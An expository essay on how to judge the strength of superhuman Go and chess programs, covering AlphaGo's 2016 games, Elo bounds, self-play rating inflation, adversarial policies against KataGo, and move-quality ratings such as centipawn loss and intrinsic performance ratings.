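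In *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero*, a user of the Online Go Server forum reports testing Lee Sedol's move 78 with Leela Zero. The program gave AlphaGo a winning chance of more than 80% after move 77. It then searched for White's best move with about 5 million playouts and never considered Lee's. The user also had two copies of the program play on from Lee's move, with 2 million playouts a move. The copy playing Black chose the same replies as AlphaGo until move 83, when it played differently and went on to win.

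One continuation is weak evidence, and a program that had overlooked move 78 may also have overlooked White's best follow-up. Still, Myungwan Kim reached a similar verdict without a program. He judged that move 78 fails if Black answers at L10, next to Lee's stone, according to a 2018 post in a discussion of the same test on another forum. AlphaGo answered at K10, and the poster understood that Leela Zero didn't find L10 either. Other professionals had pointed out the same refutation during the live commentaries.

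In this position, human experts found both the surprising move and the answer to it, while two programs missed the answer. Other experts, including the professional Gu Li, called move 78 divine. Their praise reflects how hard the move was to see more than how good it was. The move was excellent against this version of AlphaGo and probably a mistake against perfect play, but Lee was already so far behind that he had little to lose.

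### Game 5, move by move

DeepMind published AlphaGo's estimates for game 5 in Fan's commentary. AlphaGo played White again. The table compares the estimates with opinions of the same positions, some of them from Ormerod's report for Go Game Guru.

| After move | AlphaGo's win probability | Human opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | Nie: White is better |
| 58 | almost unchanged | Go Game Guru: Lee has taken the lead |
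| 68 | above 70% | Lee is pleased with his gains, in Fan's reading |
| 80 | 76% | Fan: Lee has retreated when he should have pushed into the centre |
| 90 | 84% | Go Game Guru: AlphaGo has drawn level |
| 106 | 86% | Fan: Black's game is very difficult |
| 144 | 92% | Fan: White is winning whatever Black does |

Fan knew AlphaGo's numbers when he wrote, so only the other opinions are independent of them. At move 90, Go Game Guru thought the game was even, while AlphaGo's evaluation made it a favourite by more than five to one. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Edges Lee Sedol in Game 5 to Win Google DeepMind Challenge* (2016) reports that commentators went back and forth about who was leading until the very end. Lee resigned a couple of points behind.

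The disagreement began with moves 48 to 58, in which AlphaGo lost a group of stones in the lower right corner. Commentators thought it had blundered, and Hassabis himself called it a bad mistake. Fan studied the data, found that AlphaGo's estimated win probability had barely moved, and argued that the lost stones still had some use. But a steady estimate doesn't prove that the sequence was harmless. In game 4 the estimate also stayed at about 70% after a losing mistake, because the network that had missed the right move was also assessing the result. Analysis by an independent program would be better evidence than the commentators' judgment or AlphaGo's own estimate.

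Fan thinks that misjudging the position affected Lee's play. With move 79, Lee turned back to make his group safe instead of extending into the centre. Fan guesses that Lee would have extended in nine games out of ten, but held back because his gains on the left made him feel he was ahead. AlphaGo also rated the extension as the better move, and rated the result after it as uncertain. If Fan is right, AlphaGo was stronger than Lee partly because it judged the score better, and this difference showed in the choice of moves as well as in the commentary.

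The figures rise in much the way that Yudkowsky described, from 56% to 92% without a single dramatic turn. It is tempting to conclude that Lee was steadily losing points, but a program's win probability can rise when its lead doesn't change at all. Suppose that White leads by 3 points throughout and that the uncertainty about the final margin shrinks as the board fills up:

| Standard deviation of the final margin | White's chance of winning with a 3-point lead |
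|---|---|
| 20 points | 56% |
| 5.7 points | 70% |
| 3 points | 84% |
| 2.1 points | 92% |

These invented figures match AlphaGo's estimates at moves 26, 68, 90 and 144 almost exactly. The real uncertainty at move 26 was probably less than 20 points for a program of this strength, so Lee's deficit probably grew somewhat. An evaluator can't tell by how much from win probabilities alone and would need an estimate of the score at each move, which KataGo can provide but AlphaGo could not.

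AlphaGo's network learned to estimate its winning chances from games against itself, so 84% is roughly the chance that AlphaGo would beat a copy of itself from that position. The true chance should be higher against a weaker opponent, but it may be much lower in unfamiliar positions, such as the one after move 78 in game 4.

The later evidence supports a narrower version of Yudkowsky's argument. In games 1 and 5, and probably in game 2, commentators called positions even, or preferred Lee's side, when AlphaGo was already the favourite. In game 3 and the first half of game 4, they recognised that it was ahead. Lee was therefore probably losing games 1, 2 and 5 for longer than most observers realised. It is harder to say how many points behind he was, because the only estimate from before the endgame is Go Magic's rough figure for game 4.

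### Experiments on expert judgement

Commentary during a famous match is poor evidence of how well experts can judge a lead, because commentators use vague words such as "close", influence one another, and are trying to entertain an audience. Psychologists have studied the same skill under better conditions in chess.

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that strong chess players owe their strength largely to better search and evaluation, and less to memory for familiar patterns than others believed. In an experiment he and Robert Reynolds published in 1982, players briefly saw positions with the pieces arranged largely at random. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker players did, but they chose better moves in them. In 1985 Holding and Pfau compared players' evaluations of positions they had to imagine a few moves ahead with their evaluations of the same positions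 set up on the board. The two evaluations agreed more closely for stronger players.

These results suggest that stronger players judge positions better. This is a problem for using a weaker player to assess a stronger one, because the weaker player is likely to judge worse in exactly the positions where the stronger one gains an advantage. But Holding compared human players with one another, so the experiments don't show how large the best players' errors are compared with an engine's.

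Lisa Schut and colleagues came closer to that question in a 2025 study in PNAS. They looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero used and human players did not. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activation space that separates positions or lines of play where the concept applies from those where it doesn't. They kept concepts that another neural network could learn from example positions and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

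In an experiment, four leading grandmasters first looked for the best continuation in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied the continuations that AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. These world-class players had therefore missed ideas that AlphaZero used, but they could close some of this gap in understanding by studying examples.

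Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to this kind of position. The team also selected positions in which human and machine play were likely to differ, so we can't infer from the results how often grandmasters misjudge ordinary positions. The players' moves were compared with AlphaZero's, but nobody asked the players how large the advantage was. A grandmaster who has learned to play AlphaZero's move might still be unable to say whether it is worth a tenth of a pawn or a whole pawn.

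### Is judgement the weak point?

Morse thinks the best humans are worse than programs at judging the positions they reach at the end of a calculation. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Morse told Lantz that he thought Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games. But Shin might read out two completely different continuations, see that each leaves him ahead by seven, eight or nine points, and have no reliable way to tell which is better. KataGo's network assesses such positions far more accurately.

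The third game fits this view. Shin began about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he lost about 7 points more through his moves than KataGo did. Morse found no move that he would call a mistake. Shin lost the points through many small slips, perhaps 0.2 points at a time. A miscalculation in Go usually loses many points at once, because a group dies or a cut succeeds. One would expect small, gradual losses from a player who calculates correctly but evaluates positions a little less well. But Shin also gave up some points on purpose to simplify the position, as Morse points out, and those were not errors of judgement.

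Morse's claim that Shin calculated at least as well as KataGo has weaker support. In game 2 Shin came through a complicated fight against the program, which Morse says no human had done before. But KataGo was playing without its mode for handicap games, and people who ran it at home with far more playouts found different moves in that fight. Part of Shin's accuracy in game 2 also came from recalling a long opening sequence he had memorised with KataGo's help, rather than from calculation. In game 1 he started a fight in the centre and lost. He also had good reason to avoid complications while he was ahead, so the match tested calculation less than three even games would have.

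Lee's game 4 gives Morse some support, since professionals found a refutation that AlphaGo and Leela Zero had missed. But this is only one position, and it is famous because AlphaGo failed in it. A fair comparison would use positions chosen before anyone knew who got them right.

An experimenter could adapt Holding's method to run such a comparison, asking Shin to read out a continuation and estimate the score at the end of it, then putting the final position on the board and asking again. If his second estimate was as far from KataGo's as his first, his judgement would be at fault, whereas an error that disappeared once he could see the stones would have come from his calculation. Morse offers no such data, and his claim is best treated as a plausible opinion from a strong observer.

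An observer's judgement can fail in the same way. While studying a game that KataGo had played against itself, Morse thought one side had overlooked a clever tactical move that came about fifty moves later and decided the game by two points. The person who had run the program checked its records and found that KataGo's search had found the move in advance. KataGo had played towards it anyway because it evaluated this as the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

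## What do win rates and ratings show when one side almost always wins?

An evaluator who counts wins doesn't have to judge positions, so they avoid the mistakes commentators made during Lee's match. But when one side hardly ever loses, each further win adds very little information.

### How much a clean sweep proves

Suppose that a program wins every game with the same probability $p$, and that the games are independent. Its chance of winning $n$ games in a row is $p^n$. The usual 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

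$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

AlphaGo Master won all sixty of its online games against professionals. A player with a win rate of $0.05^{1/60}$, or 95.1%, in each game would have a 5% chance of doing the same. Under the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a lead of $400\log_{10}(0.951/0.049)$, or about 516 points.

Longer runs raise the bound slowly. When $n$ is large, $p_{\min}$ is close to $1 - 3/n$, which gives odds of about $n/3$ to one and a lead of about $400\log_{10}(n/3)$. Doubling any large number of wins therefore adds about $400\log_{10}2$, or 120 points.

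| Record | Lowest plausible win rate | Lowest plausible Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 36.8% | −94 |
| 6–0 | 60.7% | 75 |
| 60–0 | 95.1% | 516 |
| 120–0 | 97.5% | 639 |
| 949–0 | 99.7% | 1,000 |

The first row is AlphaGo's 2017 match against Ke Jie. The lower bound on its lead is negative, so the match alone doesn't show who was stronger, as Grace pointed out. Master had also beaten Ke Jie three times online, and counting all six games raises the lower bound to 75 points. A program would have to win nearly 17,000 games in a row to prove a lead of 1,500 points this way.

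A clean sweep also sets no upper limit on the rating lead. A player with a lead of 1,000 points would win sixty games in a row 83% of the time, and one with a lead of 2,000 points would do so 99.9% of the time, so the record barely helps to distinguish them. A single defeat would have been more useful than sixty further wins, because a record of 59–1 would let an evaluator put the lead above about 430 points and below about 1,230, each with 95% confidence.

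Master's games did not fit the assumptions, since it faced 44 different professionals, from a 1 dan in the first game to the best players in the world. The bound of 95.1% still holds for its average chance of winning, because for a given average, a clean sweep is most likely when the chance is the same in every game. Its chance against the strongest opponents could have been lower. If Master was certain to win half of the games, the other thirty show a lead of only about 390 points over the players who had a chance.

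Nearly all the games were also fast. In *AlphaGo second paper released*, a 2017 forum thread, one participant reported a professional's opinion that players play 4 or 5 points worse in quick games than at normal speed. A lead measured at 20 seconds a move may therefore be larger than the lead over the same people with two hours each. Finally, none of the professionals had a copy of Master to practise on, which is important for understanding what later happened to KataGo.

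### Ratings built from chains of programs

Programs get ratings far above any human's by beating other programs. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, which is 327 points above Master and 1,446 above the version that beat Lee Sedol. A lead of 1,446 points predicts one defeat in about 4,100 games. In the only direct match between Zero and the Lee version, a smaller Zero network trained for three days won all 100 games. That result supports a lead of at least 607 points, and the rest of the 1,446 comes from adding up smaller rating gaps between programs.

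Each smaller rating gap has its own error. Zero's 89–11 win over Master corresponds to a lead of 363 points, with a 95% interval from about 250 to 490. The published gap is 327 points, which is as close as one could expect given that uncertainty and the different time limits. It comes mainly from a separate tournament at five seconds a move, while each side had two hours in the match.

The larger worry is whether the chain of comparisons extends to human players at all. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because its ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Those matches came to ten games, and Fan and Lee played only the two weakest versions. Every rating above the Lee version's 3,739 is based on games between programs.

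In a question-and-answer session quoted in *AlphaGo second paper released*, David Silver said that AlphaGo is "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself" because it learns from self-play. He was explaining why handicap games between versions did not predict handicap games against people, but the same caution applies to even games. If an old version overrates a certain shape, it will steer towards that shape in game after game, and a new version that has learned to punish the mistake will win most of those games. The new version gains no advantage from this against a human who never plays the shape.

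Small distortions of this kind add up along a chain. If there are six versions and each beats the one before it in 75% of games, the five gaps are 191 points each, and the last version is rated 954 points above the first. But if each improvement is worth only a 65% win rate against people, the real gain is 538 points. A human as strong as the first version would then win one game in 23 against the last, rather than the one in about 240 that the chain's ratings imply.

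KataGo's ratings have the same limitation. By November 2026, volunteers had run more than 2.1 million rating games for the project, and 958 networks had been uploaded. KataGo's developers say on their training site that the ratings may be "mildly inflated" because the networks play only one another, and that they match a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. They also estimate that each doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 Elo points. Eight times the computing power, or three doublings, would then raise a rating by 450 to 750 points with the same network, so a rating depends on a program's thinking time as well as its network.

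### The same three points, at two different ratings

Even a correct rating gap doesn't show how many points better the stronger player is. Participants in *AlphaGo second paper released* discussed this by comparing two great players of the past. Go Seigen seemed able to give other top players a handicap, whereas Lee Changho seemed reliably better than everyone else, but only by a point or two. One participant guessed that AlphaGo Zero was more like "an infallible Lee Changho".

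A rating gap measures a player's advantage relative to the variation in results. Suppose a player is 3 points better than the opponent on average, and the final margin is normally distributed around that figure. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the better player wins 62% of games, a lead of 84 Elo points. If both players are more consistent and the standard deviation is 2 points, the same 3-point advantage wins 93% of games, a lead of 458 Elo points. Since strong programs vary less than human amateurs, a gap of 100 Elo points between programs may correspond to a much smaller average margin.

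### How draws hide a lead in chess

In chess the ratings of the best engines err in the opposite direction and make differences look small. A slight advantage in Go still decides the game, because of the half point in the komi, but in chess it usually ends in a draw. If a share $d$ of the games are drawn and the stronger side wins all the others, it scores $1 - d/2$. Its lead can then be no more than

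$$400\log_{10}\frac{1-d/2}{d/2}.$$

With 90% draws the limit is 35 points, and with 98% it is 7. An engine could be unbeatable and still appear barely ahead. AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish is a milder case. *Truth from Zero* reports that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which comes to the 100-point lead given earlier.

By 2022, balanced openings had almost stopped separating the top engines. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and a developer of the engine Komodo, reported in the forum thread *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022) that four versions of Stockfish and the latest Komodo Dragon were all within four Elo points on the CCRL rapid list, a leading rating list. The next six engines were within about a dozen points of them. In 2023 Stockfish's developers dropped balanced openings from their regression tests, which compare new versions with old ones, because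 so few games had a winner.

Testers now often start games from positions where one side has a clear advantage, close to the border between a win and a draw. The engines play each position twice, swapping colours. Kaufman expects the two games between equal engines to produce roughly one win and one draw. A stronger engine can outscore its opponent by winning from the better side and drawing from the worse one.

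Unbalanced openings magnify differences between engines. In *Dragon 2.6 elo so far* (2021), a participant asked why Dragon had lost to a development version of Stockfish by 10.5 to 19.5, a gap of 108 Elo points. Kaufman attributed the gap to the tournament's unbalanced openings and added that the effect grows when engines use more processor threads. Thirty games are too few to establish the size of the gap, but a lead measured with unbalanced openings can't be compared with one measured with balanced openings.

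Another remedy is to change the unit. Normalised Elo divides the winner's excess score by the variation between games:

$$\text{nElo} = \frac{800}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{\bar{s}-0.5}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score in one game. The constant makes the result agree with ordinary Elo when two nearly equal players never draw. Draws reduce $\sigma$, so they shrink the normalised lead less than they shrink the Elo lead. For AlphaZero's match, $\sigma$ is 0.224 and the normalised lead is 217. The same 64–36 score without draws would give 101.

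When each opening is played twice, testers calculate $\sigma$ from pairs of games so that the advantage of the better side cancels out. Krisztian Peocz reported results for a new version of the engine Renegade in *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026). Against its predecessor, the new version won 3,775 games, lost 1,199 and drew 5,026. Of the 5,000 pairs, it won both games in 137, won 2,621 pairs by 1.5 to 0.5, tied 1,923 and lost 319 by the same one-point margin. These pair results give a $\sigma$ of 0.232.

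A third option is to ignore draws. A participant in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* says that, as a rule of thumb, ignoring draws roughly doubles the rating lead when openings are near the border between a win and a draw. Renegade's result fits this rule fairly well.

| Match | Ordinary Elo lead | Normalised lead | Lead without draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero against Stockfish, 2017 | 100 | 217 | at least 379 |
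| Renegade 1.3.0 against 1.2.0, 2026 | 92 | 193 | 199 |

The last figure for AlphaZero is a lower bound because it also comes from a score with no losses, 28–0. In the same thread, the programmer Ed Schröder posted a rating list without draws that rated Stockfish 13 at 4,098, with an error of about 51 points.

Ordinary Elo predicts the score of the next match, and normalised Elo shows how many games a tester needs to detect the difference, but neither is the true lead. Neither helps with a result like Master's 60–0 record, where every score is the same, so $\sigma$ is zero and the normalised lead has no finite value.

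### The player who beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

All these ratings assume that a single number can describe strength, so if A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, A's lead over C is the sum of the two gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained programs that beat KataGo almost every time but lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily.

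Their method resembles self-play, except that the new program, the adversary, plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It has no access to the network's weights and no special powers in the game. The team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

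The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, though it was trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, when the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had learned. When the team forbade KataGo to pass while that could still affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

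A second adversary, trained against the protected KataGo, learned to exploit a weakness in how KataGo plays the game. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human who knows the trick can easily avoid it. Against an unprotected KataGo with 4,096 playouts a move, enough to make it much stronger than any person, this cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used 10 million playouts a move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

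On the Elo scale, a 97.3% win rate is a lead of more than 600 points. No set of ratings can put the adversary 600 points above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs and the amateurs above the adversary, because the three leads would have to add up to zero. In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, so such circles should be rare near the top. KataGo is near the top but the adversary is not, and evidently a circle can form even when one of its players is very strong.

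People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

### Three attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 playouts a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a version using 4,096 playouts a move.

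In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings.

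The two defences based on extra training largely stopped the old attacks. The vision transformer, with 512 playouts a move, still lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it. All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The table gives the best-known results. Both figures for December 2023 come from one adversary, and each of the other rows has a different one. The 27% figure comes from the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

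| Program under attack | Playouts per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs about 64 playouts to play at a superhuman level. The May 2024 network lost most of its games against the adversary while using about a thousand times that many playouts. The increase from December to May does not show that KataGo got worse, because the adversaries also changed.

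The defences did increase the compute needed to train a successful attack. After the nine rounds, a fresh adversary won 81% of games against KataGo with 512 playouts but only 4% with 4,096, and further training did not help it. The 42% in the table came from an adversary trained for longer, using about a quarter of the compute that went into training the defended program. Most attacks that worked were new variants of the ring, but one got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, then used the rule against repeating positions to bring a dead group back to life. It won 91% of games at 512 playouts.

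KataGo's main training run has since adopted a larger network, in May 2024, and on 25 August 2026 the developers uploaded its first transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than earlier models. The closest evidence is mixed on whether this will remove the weakness. The vision transformer in the table was just as vulnerable, although it was also weaker than KataGo. In a small test based on 24 of the adversary's games, a hybrid of convolutional network and transformer had a 24% chance of falling for the attack, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that meets only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way. If they are right, a new architecture trained by self-play may well have the same problem.

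### Average and worst-case strength

KataGo's strength therefore needs at least two numbers. Let $p_j$ be its chance of beating opponent $j$, and $w_j$ the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

$$p_{\text{average}} = \sum_j w_j\,p_j, \qquad p_{\text{worst}} = \min_j p_j.$$

Ratings and win rates estimate something like an agent's average performance against the opponents in the sample. An agent's win rate against an adversary is an upper limit on its worst-case win rate. For the December 2023 network with 4,096 playouts, the average win rate against people who play normal Go must be close to 100%, but the worst-case win rate is at most 35%.

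The same applies to margins. Suppose a program beats ordinary opponents by 30 points on average but loses by 60 to anyone who knows a certain trick. If one opponent in a hundred knows it, the worst-case margin is −60, but the average margin falls only from 30 points to 29.1. An evaluator who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Playing more games against the usual opponents doesn't solve this. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. A failed search for an adversary is also weak evidence of robustness unless we know how much effort went into it. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the computation an attacker needs. Their new adversary needed about 500 days on a single graphics processor to win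 60% of games against the hardened KataGo with 256 playouts, and after 1,401 days it still won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 playouts.

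## How can players be rated from their moves instead of their results?

A chess game has only one result, but each player makes dozens of decisions in it. When one side wins every game, an evaluator learns almost nothing from further results, but the moves still differ in quality. The evaluator can grade each move by how much it lowers a reference engine's evaluation of the player's position. The average of these drops is the player's average centipawn loss.

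### The 2006 comparison of world champions

Guid and Bratko used this measure in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006) to compare fourteen world champions, many of whom never played each other. They used the chess engine Crafty to grade more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 world championship match games. Crafty searched 12 plies (moves by one side) deep, and 13 in endgames. They started grading at move 12 because opening knowledge has improved so much that including earlier moves would have favoured recent champions.

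Guid and Bratko left out moves where both the best move and the move played had evaluations more than two pawns from equality. This removes many of the slack moves players make when clearly winning and the traps they set when clearly losing.

The table shows half of the champions. A blunder is a move that loses more than a pawn.

| Champion | Average loss (centipawns) | Blunders | Average loss in equally complex positions |
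|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 10.1 | 1.1% | 11.1 |
| Kramnik | 10.6 | 1.6% | 10.5 |
| Kasparov | 12.9 | 1.9% | 13.0 |
| Petrosian | 13.4 | 1.5% | 13.6 |
| Fischer | 13.8 | 2.6% | 13.7 |
| Tal | 14.9 | 2.7% | 14.6 |
| Steinitz | 23.0 | 5.4% | 22.2 |

José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss, but he played the simplest positions. To measure complexity, Guid and Bratko had Crafty search each position at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Whenever a deeper search changed the best move, they added the difference in evaluation between the best and second-best moves to the position's complexity score. They then calculated each champion's expected loss if all fourteen had faced the same mixture of simple and complex positions, and Vladimir Kramnik's was the lowest.

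These figures don't show how far the champions were from perfect play. Crafty's own choices have a loss of zero by definition, even when they are bad, so Kasparov's 12.9 doesn't mean that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves, as some readers thought. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* objects that average loss measures a player's distance from the engine rather than the player's errors, and that an engine's tuning may bring it closer to some players' style. The same problem affects comparisons between eras. According to *Exact, Exacting*, champions' average centipawn loss fell markedly from about 2007. Players had probably become more accurate by training with engines, but such training also makes their choices more like an engine's.

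### Was Crafty a good enough judge?

Crafty's rating was about 2620, lower than many of the champions'. Readers objected that a weaker player cannot grade a stronger one, and some suspected that Crafty favoured players of its own strength.

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) replied that an engine doesn't have to be stronger than the players to rank them. They repeated the grading with searches from 2 to 12 plies deep. Even at shallow depths, Capablanca stayed ahead of the other champions, and Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz stayed at the bottom. They also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko later used three stronger engines. The ranking from the strongest, Rybka 3, was similar to Crafty's, except that Kasparov placed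 ahead of Karpov and Fischer scored much better.

A weak engine can rank players well if its mistakes affect them all about equally, because the mistakes then cancel out in the comparison. The mistakes still affect the scores themselves, which differed considerably from engine to engine. Ten program versions gave one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca scores ranging from −0.35 to +0.20. The champions were at most a few hundred rating points stronger than Crafty, so the result may not hold for players much stronger than the reference engine.

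Guid and Bratko offered another defence in 2006. They found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a game's outcome and the difference between the two opponents' average losses in that game. This test is less demanding than it seems, because if one player gives up more centipawns than the other, the evaluation shifts in the opponent's favour by roughly the difference. The correlation therefore shows mainly that Crafty's evaluations distinguished winning positions from losing ones.

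### Valuing every legal move

Average loss also ignores how hard each choice was. If the best move is two pawns better than any other, nearly everyone finds it. If five moves are equally good, a player who picks one of them at random loses nothing. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) therefore uses the evaluations of all the reasonable moves in a position, not just those of the best move and the move played.

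Their reference engine was Rybka 3, which searched to a reported depth of 13 plies. It evaluated up to 50 moves in each position and stopped analysing those more than four pawns worse than the best. Let $v_0$ be the evaluation of the best move and $v_i$ the evaluation of another move, both in pawns and from the point of view of the player to move.

The plain difference $v_0 - v_i$ turned out to be a poor measure of a mistake. In a large collection of tournament games, players with an advantage of a little over half a pawn had almost twice the average error of players in nearly equal positions. At the same disadvantage the error was more than twice as large. Strong masters are unlikely to play half as well as soon as they are half a pawn ahead. Regan and Haworth suggest that people perceive differences in value in proportion to the overall advantage, and so they replaced the plain difference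 with

$$\delta_i = \int_{v_i}^{v_0} \frac{dz}{1+|z|}.$$

Under this scaling, dropping half a pawn from an equal position counts as an error of $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. Dropping from +2 to +1.5 counts as an error of $\ln 3 - \ln 2.5 = 0.18$, less than half as much. The scaling also reduces the relative difference between large blunders. From an equal position, a five-pawn blunder counts 1.6 times as much as a two-pawn blunder instead of 2.5 times, which makes sense if both lose the game.

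### From values to probabilities

Regan and Haworth then describe a player of a given strength as someone who chooses each move with a certain probability. A player has two parameters, $s$ and $c$, which give each move a weight:

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}.$$

The best move has a weight of 1, and worse moves have smaller weights. The probabilities follow from

$$p_i = p_0^{1/y_i}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1,$$

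where $p_0$ is the probability of the best move. A simpler method would divide each weight by the sum of the weights, but Regan and Haworth found that using powers fitted the data better.

The parameter $s$, for sensitivity, is the size of mistake that a player begins to notice. A player with a small $s$ distinguishes between moves that differ only slightly. A larger value of the parameter $c$, for consistency, gives more weight to mistakes smaller than $s$ and less to mistakes larger than $s$, so a player with a high $c$ rarely makes a very bad move. When $\delta_i = s$, the weight is $1/e$ whatever the value of $c$.

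Suppose that a position has three candidate moves, A, B and C, with evaluations of +0.50, +0.40 and +0.10. Their scaled losses are 0, $\ln 1.5 - \ln 1.4 = 0.069$ and $\ln 1.5 - \ln 1.1 = 0.310$. For players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, Regan and Haworth's fitted values are $s = 0.080$ and $c = 0.513$. For B this gives

$$\frac{1}{y_B} = e^{(0.069/0.080)^{0.513}} = e^{0.927} = 2.53,$$

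and the same calculation for C gives 7.42. The probability of A is then the solution of

$$p + p^{2.53} + p^{7.42} = 1,$$

which is 0.64. The table compares this player with one rated 1600, a good club player, for whom $s = 0.168$ and $c = 0.436$.

| Move | Evaluation | Scaled loss | Chosen by a 2700 player | Chosen by a 1600 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.50 | 0 | 64% | 56% |
| B | +0.40 | 0.069 | 32% | 32% |
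| C | +0.10 | 0.310 | 4% | 12% |

The two players choose B equally often. They differ mainly in how often they choose C, a mistake that the 1600 player makes about three times as often. Even a choice of C is therefore only weak evidence about who is playing, so an evaluator needs hundreds or thousands of decisions.

### Fitting the parameters to players of known strength

To connect the parameters with Elo ratings, Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players had ratings close to a round number such as 2700, 2600 or 2500 (within 10 points for most levels). Each group contained roughly 5,000 to 25,000 decisions. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where either side led by more than three pawns.

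They tried two standard ways of fitting $s$ and $c$ and rejected both. When they chose the values that made the observed moves most probable, the model's predictions of the average error were badly off. When they matched the average error and the share of best moves directly, the model predicted the wrong frequencies for the second-best move, the third-best and so on.

Regan and Haworth settled on a method that lines up the moves in each position from best to worst along a scale from 0 to 1, giving each move a length equal to its probability. In the example above, the 2700 player's move A runs from 0 to 0.64, B from 0.64 to 0.96 and C from 0.96 to 1. If the model is right, 30% of the players' choices should fall below 0.30 on this scale and 80% below 0.80, with a move that straddles the mark counting partly on each side. They searched a grid of values of $s$ and $c$ for the pair that best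 matched these expected percentages, checked at steps of 0.05 along the scale. Since $c$ varied little, they replaced its fitted values with a straight line against Elo rating and then fitted $s$ again.

| Elo rating, 2006–2009 | $s$ | $c$ | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Average scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 0.093 | 0.499 | 53.1% | 0.071 |
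| 2300 | 0.111 | 0.485 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 0.471 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 0.457 | 45.0% | 0.125 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The share of moves that match the engine's first choice falls by less than a quarter from the top of the table to the bottom, while the average loss more than doubles. The size of a player's mistakes is therefore a much better indicator of strength than how often the player agrees with the engine. The relationship is less regular among weaker players, where the 1800 group, for example, made slightly smaller mistakes than the 1900 group.

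### The intrinsic performance rating

With this table an evaluator can turn a set of moves into a rating. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, fit $s$ and $c$ to the moves, then calculate the average loss that a player with those values would have on a fixed set of positions. These positions come from the world championship tournaments of 2005 and 2007 and the match of 2006. Because everyone gets a predicted loss on the same positions, players whose own games were quiet or wild become easier to compare. A straight line fitted to the groups from 2200 to 2700 converts the predicted loss, $AE_e$, into an intrinsic performance rating:

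$$\text{IPR} = 3571 - 15413 \cdot AE_e.$$

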